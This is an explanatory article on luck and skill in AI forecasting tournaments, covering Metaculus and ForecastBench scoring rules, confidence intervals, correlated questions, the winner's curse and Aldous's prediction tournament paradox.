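# Luck and skill in AI forecasting tournaments, and what a winning bot shows

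## How does an AI forecasting tournament work, and what does its leaderboard report?

In an AI forecasting tournament, computer programs called bots predict real events, and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. Most bots combine a language model with search tools and some ordinary code. A bot reads a question, searches the news and returns a probability. In early 2026 the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

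Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run tournaments for bots since 2024. The programme is now called FutureEval, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts its prizes at $175,000 a year. The bots answer questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This avoids leakage, a problem in tests on past questions, where a model's training data or search results can reveal the outcome. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives leakage as one reason to discount several published claims that bots had matched the best human forecasters.

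Readers treat the rankings as evidence of what AI can do. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander used tournament standings to argue that bots had become about as good as top human forecasters. He also acknowledged that luck plays a large part in any such contest. How much luck matters depends on what the scores measure.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. A forecast of 70% allows for both outcomes, so it is neither right nor wrong on a single question. Organisers grade each forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number.

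Under a *proper* scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. An obvious formula, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster answers 17% and averages 0.72 over many rolls, while someone who knows the odds but answers 5% averages 0.80.

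Two proper rules dominate the field. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) is one of many evaluations that average it over all their questions. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

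$$\text{log score} = \ln(P(\text{outcome}))$$

On a yes-or-no question, the log score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. For the chance that a fair die lands on a given number, an honest forecast of 17% averages −0.45, an exaggerated 5% averages −0.54, and an overcautious 30% averages −0.50.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a log score can fall without limit. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. Metaculus therefore keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. All its scores are based on the log score, so one overconfident error can undo the gains from many good forecasts.

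Now take one question, on which a bot gives 70% and a human forecaster gives 60%. Metaculus compares two entrants with a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\text{head-to-head} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_\text{bot}}{p_\text{human}}\right)$$

If the answer is Yes, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.70/0.60) = +15.4. If the answer is No, the formula uses the probabilities of No, 30% and 40%, and the bot scores 100 × ln(0.30/0.40) = −28.8. The loss is larger than the gain because the difference of ten percentage points is a sixth of 60% but a quarter of 40%.

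Suppose the true chance was exactly 70%, as the bot forecast. Over many such questions, it would gain an average of 0.7 × 15.4 − 0.3 × 28.8, or about 2.2 points per question. It would still lose almost 29 points on three questions in ten, so the result of a single question can hide its small average advantage.

The peer score extends the comparison to a whole field. For each question, Metaculus takes the difference between an entrant's log score and every other entrant's, averages those differences, and multiplies by 100:

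$$\text{peer score} = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln p - \ln p_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of other entrants and $p_i$ is the probability that entrant $i$ gave to what happened. If a third entrant gives 50% on the question above and the answer is Yes, the 70% forecast scores +24.5, the 60% forecast +1.4 and the 50% forecast −25.9. These scores sum to zero because every difference appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With only two entrants, the formula reduces to the head-to-head score.

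An ordinary peer score averages over the whole time a question is open, so a good forecast raises the score more if it is made early. A *spot* peer score uses only the forecast standing at one moment, which in the bot tournament is when the question closes. On numeric questions, where the forecast is a spread of probability over possible values, the score replaces $p$ with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value.

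### Three contests

The Metaculus bot tournament runs three seasons a year, each with a $50,000 prize pool and, according to Metaculus, 300 to 500 questions. In Spring 2026, each week's batch of questions opened one at a time, every two hours around the clock, and each question closed after an hour and a half. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* lists entry rules that ban a human in the loop, require a written explanation with every forecast, and limit each person to one prize-eligible bot. Developers may change their bots mid-season.

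About a third of the questions also go to ten Pros, human forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their strong track records. In Spring 2026 the Pros had three days to forecast each question, while the bots had ninety minutes. The Pros could also read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see.

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots on the same leaderboard, though bots cannot win prizes. It also has three seasons a year but is much smaller, with a $5,000 prize pool per season, according to Metaculus, and about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Questions can stay open for months, entrants revise their forecasts as news arrives, and scores are averaged over time. Most entrants are casual. The Spring 2026 Cup drew 1,130 people, according to Metaculus, and only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

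ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has no seasons, and developers can enter any round. The institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* describes the schedule. Each round, the institute publishes 500 questions at midnight UTC, and entrants have until the end of that day to upload forecasts. Scoring begins after 14 days, and an entry joins the leaderboard after 50 days.

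All ForecastBench questions are yes-or-no. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Manifold. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes the score as a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty and rescaled so that 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The institute used this benchmark as the basis for its July 2026 announcement that AI had probably reached parity with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

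### The Spring 2026 leaderboard

The Spring 2026 season of the bot tournament is a good running example because *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) lists its top ten with a margin of error for each. Metaculus asked 327 questions between 7 January and 15 April and annulled 30, which left 297. Of these, 56% were yes-or-no, 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice. The yes-or-no questions resolved No twice as often as Yes.

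The leaderboard covers 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers. The rest are Metac Bots, which Metaculus runs itself with one shared prompt and different language models, so that differences between them come mostly from the model. (Metaculus elsewhere counts 65 Metac Bots, which would make the total 176.)

| Rank | Bot | Sum of spot peer scores | Average per question | 95% interval for the average | Questions answered (derived) |
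|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 | 288 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 | 290 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 | 296 |
| 4 | manticAI | 4,690 | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 | 293 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 | 228 |
| 6 | cassi | 4,093 | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 | 289 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 4,002 | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 | 297 |
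| 8 | CumulativeBot | 3,942 | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 | 246 |
| 9 | mmBot | 3,816 | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 | 290 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 3,750 | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 | 270 |

The last column is the sum divided by the average, which gives the number of questions each bot answered. The averages do not fall steadily down the table because this number varies. Preseen-Chestnut has almost the same average as Preseen-Atlas but sits three places lower because it answered 62 fewer questions. CumulativeBot matches manticAI's average but finishes four places behind it.

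Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores to keep those with short lucky runs off the top of the leaderboard. When a bot answers few questions, a few lucky outcomes can greatly raise its average. The bot futuresearch answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and winstonBot answered 137 and finished 21st, but both would have placed in the top five by average score.

Ranking bots by the sum of their scores also gives good bots a reason to answer every question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets the score for a skipped question at 0, the field's average on that question, so a good bot loses ground by skipping and a bad one gains. Prize money is proportional to the square of the sum, which strengthens the incentive. GreeneiBot2's sum is 1.45 times that of the tenth-placed bot, so its prize is about 2.1 times as large. The drawback is that the ranking reflects participation as well as accuracy.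 A developer who joins in March, or whose server fails for a week, drops down the table even if their bot forecasts as well as before.

An average peer score of 18.9 means that GreeneiBot2 typically assigned the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the rest of the field did (taking the field's geometric mean). The score depends on the field as well as the bot, so the same forecasts would score higher against weaker opponents. As a reference point, Metaculus reports that the Community Prediction, a running median of all forecasters on its main site, averages 14.8 there. It warns against a direct comparison because the bots are not ordinary Metaculus users.

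Some of the scoring has little to do with forecasting skill. On numeric questions whose answer had to be a whole number, some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. That raised their scores without making the forecasts any better, and Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it found them. Its system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots are not penalized for their worst answers. Some questions also count for less because their outcomes were likely to be correlated. When Metaculus recalculated the bot-only part of the tournament without weights, the same ten bots led, but the eighth and tenth swapped places.

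### Observed scores and true scores

GreeneiBot2's 18.9 is an observed score, the average it got on 288 particular questions. Metaculus could easily have asked 288 others about the same months and the same sorts of subject, and the average would have come out somewhat different. The *true score* is the average an entrant would get over an unlimited supply of similar questions against the same field. A claim that one bot forecasts better than another is a claim about true scores, and nobody can observe those. (For a bot whose developer kept changing it, even the true score is a blend of several versions.)

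The *standard error* is the typical distance between an observed average and the true score. The usual estimate takes the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, $s$, and divides it by the square root of the number of questions, $n$:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is larger when scores vary more from question to question, and smaller when there are more questions. GreeneiBot2's published interval implies a standard error of about 1.9 points (derived).

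A *95% confidence interval* runs about two standard errors either side of the observed average, here from 15.2 to 22.6. If Metaculus could rerun the season many times with fresh questions and compute an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. This holds for a bot chosen before the season starts, but may not hold for one that gets attention because it came first.

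The intervals in the table are about nine points wide on average (derived), but first place is only five points ahead of tenth. Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten bots was clearly ahead of the others.

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In Spring 2026, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten leading bots into one team and compared it with the team of ten Pros on their 99 shared questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 head-to-head points per question, with a p-value of 0.247. If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would still lead by at least that much in about one season in four.

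That p-value is one-sided, meaning it counts only gaps in the Pros' favour. A two-sided p-value counts gaps in either direction and is normally twice as large. Neither gives the probability that the two teams are equal, and a high p-value does not establish a tie. The 95% interval for the same comparison runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with a Pro lead of nearly five points a question or a bot lead of more than two.

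## How much can a score on a few hundred questions move by chance?

GreeneiBot2 finished the Spring 2026 season 0.65 points per question ahead of Preseen-Atlas. Whether that lead is evidence of greater skill depends on how far chance typically moves an average over about 290 questions from a bot's true score.

### The luck in one entrant's score

Even a perfect forecaster has good and bad seasons, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulates a tournament of 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities run evenly from 5% to 95%. Aldous adds up the squared errors, so a lower total is better. If $p_i$ is the true probability of event $i$ and $q_i$ is the forecast, the expected total is

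$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2 + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The sum on the left is the penalty for forecasting badly. For an entrant who is always ten percentage points off, it is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. The sum on the right, 16.75 in this model, is the same for every entrant. Even the perfect forecaster's total varies by chance from one simulated tournament to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1.85 (derived), almost twice the penalty for always being ten points off.

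This luck shrinks slowly as questions accumulate. Suppose scores on single questions are independent and have standard deviation $s$. Each score then has variance $s^2$, the square of the standard deviation. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $n$ scores has variance $ns^2$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the average score, whose standard deviation, called the standard error, is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

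Metaculus does not list the standard deviation of each bot's scores, but it can be calculated from the 95% confidence intervals. GreeneiBot2's interval runs from 15.18 to 22.61, so half its width is 3.71. With 288 questions, that half-width equals 1.97 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.89. Multiplying by $\sqrt{288}$ gives a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. The same steps give Preseen-Atlas a standard error of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 41.

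The gap between the two bots is therefore about a third of the standard error of the winner's score, not counting the uncertainty in the runner-up's score.

Language models add some randomness of their own, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

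Here $x$ is the score a model would average on a question over many attempts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same question. Asking the model $K$ times and averaging the scores divides the second part by $K$. Metac Bots do something similar, running their prompt five times per question and combining the forecasts. Repetition does not reduce the first part, which includes the luck of which questions Metaculus asked and how the events turned out.

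### Comparing two entrants on the same questions

Much of that luck is common to everyone who answered the same questions. If an unlikely event happens, it hurts every sensible forecaster. Subtracting one entrant's score from the other's on each question removes the shared part, and the standard error of the average score difference is

$$\text{SE}_\text{diff} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

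where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the score differences and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two entrants' scores. The higher the correlation, the more noise cancels. Statisticians call this a paired comparison.

In Aldous's model, the better forecaster wins more often when both answer the same questions. If the perfect forecaster and the one who is ten points off answer separate sets of 100 questions, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about 2.7, and the perfect forecaster gets the better total only about 64% of the time (derived). When both answer the same 100 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 (derived), and the perfect forecaster wins 87% of the time in Aldous's simulations. For two imperfect forecasters with typical errors of 10 and 15 points, the better one wins 78% of the time.

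In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three language models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from the Metaculus tournament of Q2 2025. Each model forecast alone, then again after reading the others' forecasts and reasons. When the three models were different and had the same information, the group's log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Log loss had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across questions, but the change in log loss had a standard deviation of only 0.117.

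Both rounds used the same questions, so the standard error of the gap was 0.008, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.017). If the rounds had used different questions, the standard error would have been about 0.061, three times the gap (derived). When each model had different information, the improvement was slightly larger, at 0.022, but the changes were twice as variable and the p-value was 0.18.

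Peer scores already include some of this benefit, because each one subtracts the field's average log score on the question. GreeneiBot2's standard deviation of 32 is calculated after that subtraction. The top bots probably still share some luck relative to the field, since many of them use similar models and read similar news. Metaculus does not report how strongly their scores are correlated. The standard error of the gap between GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas would be 2.2 if their correlation were 0.5, and 1.1 if it were 0.9 (both derived). A lead of 0.65 is well under one standard error in either case.

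For the same reason, overlapping intervals do not prove that two bots are equally good. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that one error bar per model generally cannot support comparisons between models on a leaderboard. A reader needs the score differences, which formal tests of forecast accuracy also use.

Metaculus computes score differences when it compares the bot team with the Pros. In Spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. Its half-width of 3.62 implies a standard error of 1.82 and a standard deviation of about 18 points for the differences (derived). On the same questions, the standard deviation of peer scores was about 30 for GreeneiBot2 and 32 for the top Pro (derived). The differences vary less partly because they compare scores on the same questions. Combining ten forecasters into a team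 also reduces the variation, because a single wild forecast has little effect on the median.

The noise in a paired comparison depends on how much the two sides disagree, because forecasters who nearly agree get nearly the same score whatever happens. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a bound for the Brier score. If two forecasters' probabilities differ by a root-mean-square of $\delta$ over $n$ questions, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. In Q2 2025 the interval for the bot team ran from −28.63 to −11.41 over 93 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 42 points (derived), compared with 18 in Spring 2026. This suggests that the bot team's forecasts had moved much closer to the Pros'.

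### How many questions a real gap needs

A tournament can miss a real difference in skill because it has too few questions. Its *power* is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

The required number of questions follows from the standard error. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, an observed gap counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, only half of all tournaments would find it. For 80% of them to find it, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. Since the standard error is the standard deviation over $\sqrt{n}$,

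$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times \text{SD}}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

Miller derives a version of this formula that also allows for repeated attempts at each question. The table applies it to the two standard deviations calculated above. All figures are derived and rounded.

| True gap, in head-to-head points | Questions needed if SD is 18 (Spring 2026) | Questions needed if SD is 42 (Q2 2025) |
|---|---|---|
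| 10 | 25 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 550 |
| 2.5 | 410 | 2,200 |
| 1.25 | 1,650 | 8,800 |

With 99 questions and a standard deviation of 18, Metaculus could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. If the true gap is the 1.25 points it observed, confirming it would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly seventeen seasons of Pro forecasts. Q2 2025 gave a clear answer despite its noisier scores because the Pros led by 20 points, and about 35 questions would have been enough to detect a gap that large.

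Detecting a true gap of 0.65 points between first and second place would take about 6,200 questions, even if the standard deviation were as low as 18. The Spring 2026 season had 297 questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led the bot team by 0.26 points per question the next season, down from 1.25 in the spring, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That lead and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, against 1.8 in the spring (derived). The summer data are therefore consistent with a larger Pro lead than the spring data were, even though the measured lead was smaller.

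*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) is a benchmark that has AI agents forecast Polymarket markets and scores their edge over the market price. Detecting a true edge of 0.02 in Brier score with 80% power takes about 350 resolved questions. An edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many, because halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed.

MacKay applies similar reasoning to prediction contests that the mathematics department at York ran for football tournaments. A margin of 0.02 in average Brier score would have been strong evidence that the winner was the best forecaster. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

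Scores on small subsets of questions are noisier still. In Spring 2026 the bot team trailed the Pros by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. If the standard deviation is about 18 within each type, the standard error for nine questions is about 6 points (derived). The multiple-choice result is less than one standard error from zero, so it is weak evidence that the bots do particularly badly on that type.

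### One very bad forecast

Standard errors are most reliable when scores follow a bell curve. Forecasting scores instead have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which most scores are fairly close to the average but a few are much further from it than a bell curve would predict. The log score's heavy penalty for confident mistakes contributes to this. Numeric questions can also produce very high scores, although Metaculus limits how sharply a forecaster can concentrate the probability curve.

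In the first bot tournament, in 2024, one question was whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The median bot gave 62%. mf-bot-3, a Metac Bot running on Anthropic's Claude, gave 1%. "Rockstar" won, and Metaculus reports that the bot's peer score was −383. Over a season of 288 questions, a loss of that size lowers the average by 1.3 points, twice GreeneiBot2's winning margin in Spring 2026.

The Pros had not forecast that question, so it did not count when Metaculus compared each bot with them. In September 2024 mf-bot-3 was 40th on the bots' own leaderboard but first on the leaderboard of head-to-head scores against the Pros. Metaculus attributed the difference in rankings mostly to noise.

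Fat tails also make the standard error unreliable, because a season may not include a disaster. Suppose a bot gives 1% to 20 events that each have a 5% chance. Its expected score is about 4 points per question worse than that of a forecaster who says 5%, because it falls 161 points behind on each event that happens. But in about 36% of seasons none of them happens, and the bot beats that forecaster by about 4 points on every question. Its scores in those seasons vary very little, so the interval around its average is narrow (all derived).

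Metaculus checked its intervals against *bootstrapping*, a method that does not assume a bell curve. It draws many new samples at random from the observed scores and records how much the average changes. For mf-bot-3 against the Pros, the usual method gave an interval from −14 to 28, and bootstrapping gave a narrower one, from about −8 to 20. Metaculus kept the usual method because it was more cautious, especially for bots with few questions. Neither method can fully allow for a kind of disastrous score that is missing from the data. In Spring 2026 Metaculus gave no interval for the bots' results on 21 numeric questions, because there were so few questions and the scores failed a test for the bell-curve shape.

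Large scores can also offset many small ones in an average. In Spring 2026 the Pros outscored the bot team on 64% of the shared questions, but the average difference was near zero because the bots often won by larger margins.

### Questions that move together

The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ assumes that each question provides independent evidence. In 2024 Metaculus asked, for each of 15 countries, whether it would confirm infections with one strain of mpox before January 2025. Many of these questions would resolve Yes if the disease spread, and most would resolve No if it did not. Someone who was too pessimistic about mpox would lose on most of the questions at once, so the 15 results are closer to a few independent results than to 15.

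The *effective sample size* is the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average. For a group of $m$ questions whose scores all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, it is

$$m_\text{eff} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 15 mpox questions are worth about 1.9 independent questions if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about 3.9 if it is 0.2. At a fixed correlation $\rho$, each added country helps less than the one before, and the total is never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent questions.

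Related questions can greatly increase the standard error on ordinary tests too. Miller examined DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, while allowing for questions that shared a passage gave 1.34. From these figures, the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Metaculus handles correlation by giving some questions less weight. In the 2024 tournament it turned numeric questions into sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a quantity would be greater than 0, 1 or 2. Each question in a group of $N$ logically related ones gets the weight

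$$w = \frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}$$

For a group of three questions, $\log_2 4 = 2$, so each question has a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and the group counts as 1.5 questions. For a group of 64, such as one question for each team that could win a basketball championship, $\log_2 65$ is about 6.02, so each question has a weight of 0.093 and the group counts as about 5.9 questions. A repeated question gets a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on. Metaculus uses its own judgement to weight questions that are similar but not logically linked.

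In 2024, about 40% of questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. With those weights, 100 questions would count as roughly 70, and the standard error would be about 20% larger than the unweighted formula gives (derived).

Metaculus found that weighting the questions changed the rankings considerably, even though the forecasts and outcomes were the same. On the leaderboard of 22 September 2024, the bot RyansAGI, which had forecast more than 100 questions, fell from 18th place to 36th. Metaculus's own mf-bot-1 rose from 13th to 6th. It had scored below −25 on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as 1.5 questions after weighting. Metaculus took changes this large as a sign that scores are still very noisy after 100 questions.

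The weights are only a rough correction because they depend on a group's size and not on how closely its scores move together. Under the formula for effective sample size, they imply a correlation of 0.5 in any group of three and about 0.16 in any group of 64 (derived). They also treat separate groups as independent, though a war that raises oil prices could affect questions about inflation, share prices and opinion polls in different groups. Metaculus acknowledges that its method does not capture the full covariance, meaning how each question's score moves with every other's.

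Miller's alternative is to estimate the correlation from the scores themselves:

$$\text{SE}_\text{clustered}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})$$

The sum runs over every pair of questions within each group $c$. If an entrant tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. An analyst still has to decide which questions belong together, and the estimate is poor when there are only a few groups.

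In Spring 2026, all 99 questions in the comparison with the Pros had a weight of 1. If they had consisted of 33 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size would have been about 50 and the interval would have run from roughly −6.4 to 3.9, about 40% wider than Metaculus's (derived). Nobody has published the actual correlation, so the published interval is best read as the narrowest plausible one.

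### Questions that resolve early

Counting questions as soon as they resolve can distort a leaderboard, and adding more questions does not fix this. Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. These can resolve Yes as soon as it happens, but No only at the deadline. Until then, the resolved questions are disproportionately Yes, so the leaderboard favours anyone who gives high probabilities.

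Metaculus gives the example of a ten-year tournament of 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes at some point in the decade. A perfect forecaster gives 20% on all of them, and an optimist gives 50%. After one year, about two questions have resolved, both Yes, and the optimist leads by 92 head-to-head points on each. The optimist stays ahead for nine years. In the tenth, about 80 questions resolve No, and the optimist loses 47 points on each, finishing about 19 points per question behind (the point values are derived).

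Metaculus avoided this bias in its 2024 analysis by leaving out questions that had resolved before their scheduled date, although the leaderboard on its website still included them. The bias may affect a leaderboard read halfway through a season, but it disappears once every question has reached its deadline. The questions in the Spring 2026 tournament resolved by May and Metaculus published its analysis in September, so the final table is free of it.

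## Why is the winner often not the most accurate entrant?

An entrant's observed score is its true score plus some good or bad luck. In a field of 173 bots, at least one will probably be very lucky, and the top-ranked bot is more likely than the others to be that one. Its observed score is therefore usually higher than its true score. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* and can estimate how much to subtract.

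### The luckiest of many equal bots

Suppose that 173 bots all have the same true score, and that the errors in their observed averages are independent and follow a bell curve with the same standard error. Each bot has a 0.4% chance of finishing more than 2.65 standard errors above its true score. The chance that all 173 stay below that level is 0.996 to the power of 173, or 50%, so in half of such seasons at least one bot would finish that far above its true score by luck alone.

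The average lead of the luckiest bot over many such seasons is the *expected maximum*. It depends on the number of bots (all figures derived):

| Number of equal bots | Expected lead of the luckiest, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 173 | 2.70 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

In Spring 2026, GreeneiBot2 finished 18.9 points above the field's average. That is 3.5 times the margin the top bot would typically get by luck if all 173 bots were equally accurate. Luck alone therefore cannot explain all the standings, and GreeneiBot2 is clearly more accurate than the average entrant.

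Luck could explain the order within the top ten, though. Their average scores run from 13.2 to 18.9, a range of 5.7 points, and their standard errors average about 2.3. Ten equally skilled bots with independent errors of that size would typically span about 7 points (derived).

The assumptions of independence and equal noise are only roughly true. Bots share some of their luck. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the luckiest of 173 bots would lead by about 3.8 points instead of 5.4 (derived). Unequal noise can increase the lead. For example, the bot futuresearch, with 51 questions, has a standard error of about 4.5 points if its scores vary as much as GreeneiBot2's (derived).

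Real bots also differ in skill, but the most accurate one may still be unlikely to win. For example, a bot with a true score of 18 could face ten rivals with true scores of 16, all with independent standard errors of 2. The best bot would beat any given rival in 76% of seasons but finish ahead of all ten in only about 32%, because the highest score among the rivals would average about 19.1 (derived).

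### Aldous's paradox

In that example, the best bot still wins more often than any one of its rivals. Aldous found that this isn't true in some tournaments, where the most accurate contestants almost never win.

The simulated tournament has the same 100 questions as before and 300 contestants, whose typical errors run evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. On each question, a contestant with a typical error of ten points forecasts ten points too high or too low, at random. In these simulations the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, with a typical error of about ten points, and the very best contestants never won.

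The most accurate entrants all forecast close to the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Entrants whose forecasts are ten percentage points away from those probabilities make many different errors. Most of them score worse, but a few happen to err mostly in the direction of what actually happened, and those few beat the most accurate entrants.

Aldous illustrates this with a tournament of 100 events, each with a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always answers 50% and gets a total squared error of exactly 25. A contestant who randomly answers 40% or 60% on each event averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time.

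The same arithmetic shows how much error helps most. If a contestant's typical error is $e$, the error adds $100e^2$ to the expected total, and the total has a standard deviation of $10e$. A contestant whose luck is $m$ standard deviations better than average therefore gets

$$\text{total} = 25 + 100e^2 - 10me$$

The benefit from luck grows in proportion to the error, while the penalty grows with its square, so good luck can outweigh the penalty when the error is small. Among 100 contestants, the luckiest has an $m$ of about 2.5. With that much luck, the best possible total is 23.4, reached when the contestant's forecasts are 12.5 points off (derived). This beats the perfect forecaster's total of 25.

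The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of typical errors from 0–30 points to 5–35, 10–40 and then 15–45, more accurate contestants soon won more often than less accurate ones. Even then, the winners were spread more widely across the field than one might expect.

More questions also make the most accurate entrant more likely to win. MacKay considers events with a 50% chance and a forecaster who is ten points off. That forecaster beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions, but only 2% of the time over 400. A perfect forecaster needs even more questions to reliably beat many rivals. Against 100 independent rivals who are each ten points off, a perfect forecaster would almost never come first over 100 questions, but would win about 10% of the time over 400 and about 87% over 900 (derived).

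Aldous acknowledges that the model is unrealistic in two ways. Its contestants have no consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, and their errors are independent of one another. In reality, people who rely on the same incomplete evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them will have a lucky combination of errors. Aldous also tried a version in which half the contestants always forecast too high and half always forecast too low. Near-perfect contestants then tended to win when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, and biased contestants sometimes won when events happened more or less often than that.

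There is also evidence that real tournaments can find skilled people. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, put each year's top performers in elite teams. Aldous quotes its researchers, who reported that these "superforecasters" stayed accurate over hundreds of further questions, two years in a row. That would be surprising if the winners had mostly been lucky.

Bots built on the same few language models probably share more of their errors than Aldous's contestants do, so the full paradox is unlikely in a bot tournament. The weaker result, that the best entrant often fails to win, requires only a large field and noisy scores.

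### Forecasting to win

A perfect forecaster in Aldous's model loses for lack of luck, so they can improve their chances of winning by making their forecasts less accurate. *Competing in a Prediction Tournament* (Den Rooijen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested this with the same model. One contestant pushed every forecast towards 0% or 100%, so that 25% became about 14% and 75% became about 86% (derived). The table gives that contestant's wins in 100,000 simulated tournaments. If all 300 contestants were equally good, each would win about 333 of them.

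| Typical error | Honest, rivals honest | Exaggerating, rivals honest | Honest, all rivals exaggerating | Exaggerating, all rivals exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,874 | 2,891 | 0 |
| 5 points | 318 | 1,722 | 3,084 | 202 |
| 10 points | 896 | 1,333 | 2,285 | 762 |
| 20 points | 205 | 242 | 422 | 317 |

Exaggeration helps accurate contestants a lot when their rivals are honest but hurts them when all their rivals exaggerate too, because the aim is to be different from the others. When half the rivals exaggerated, a perfect forecaster never won by being honest on every question or by exaggerating on every question, but won 379 times by exaggerating on a random half of them.

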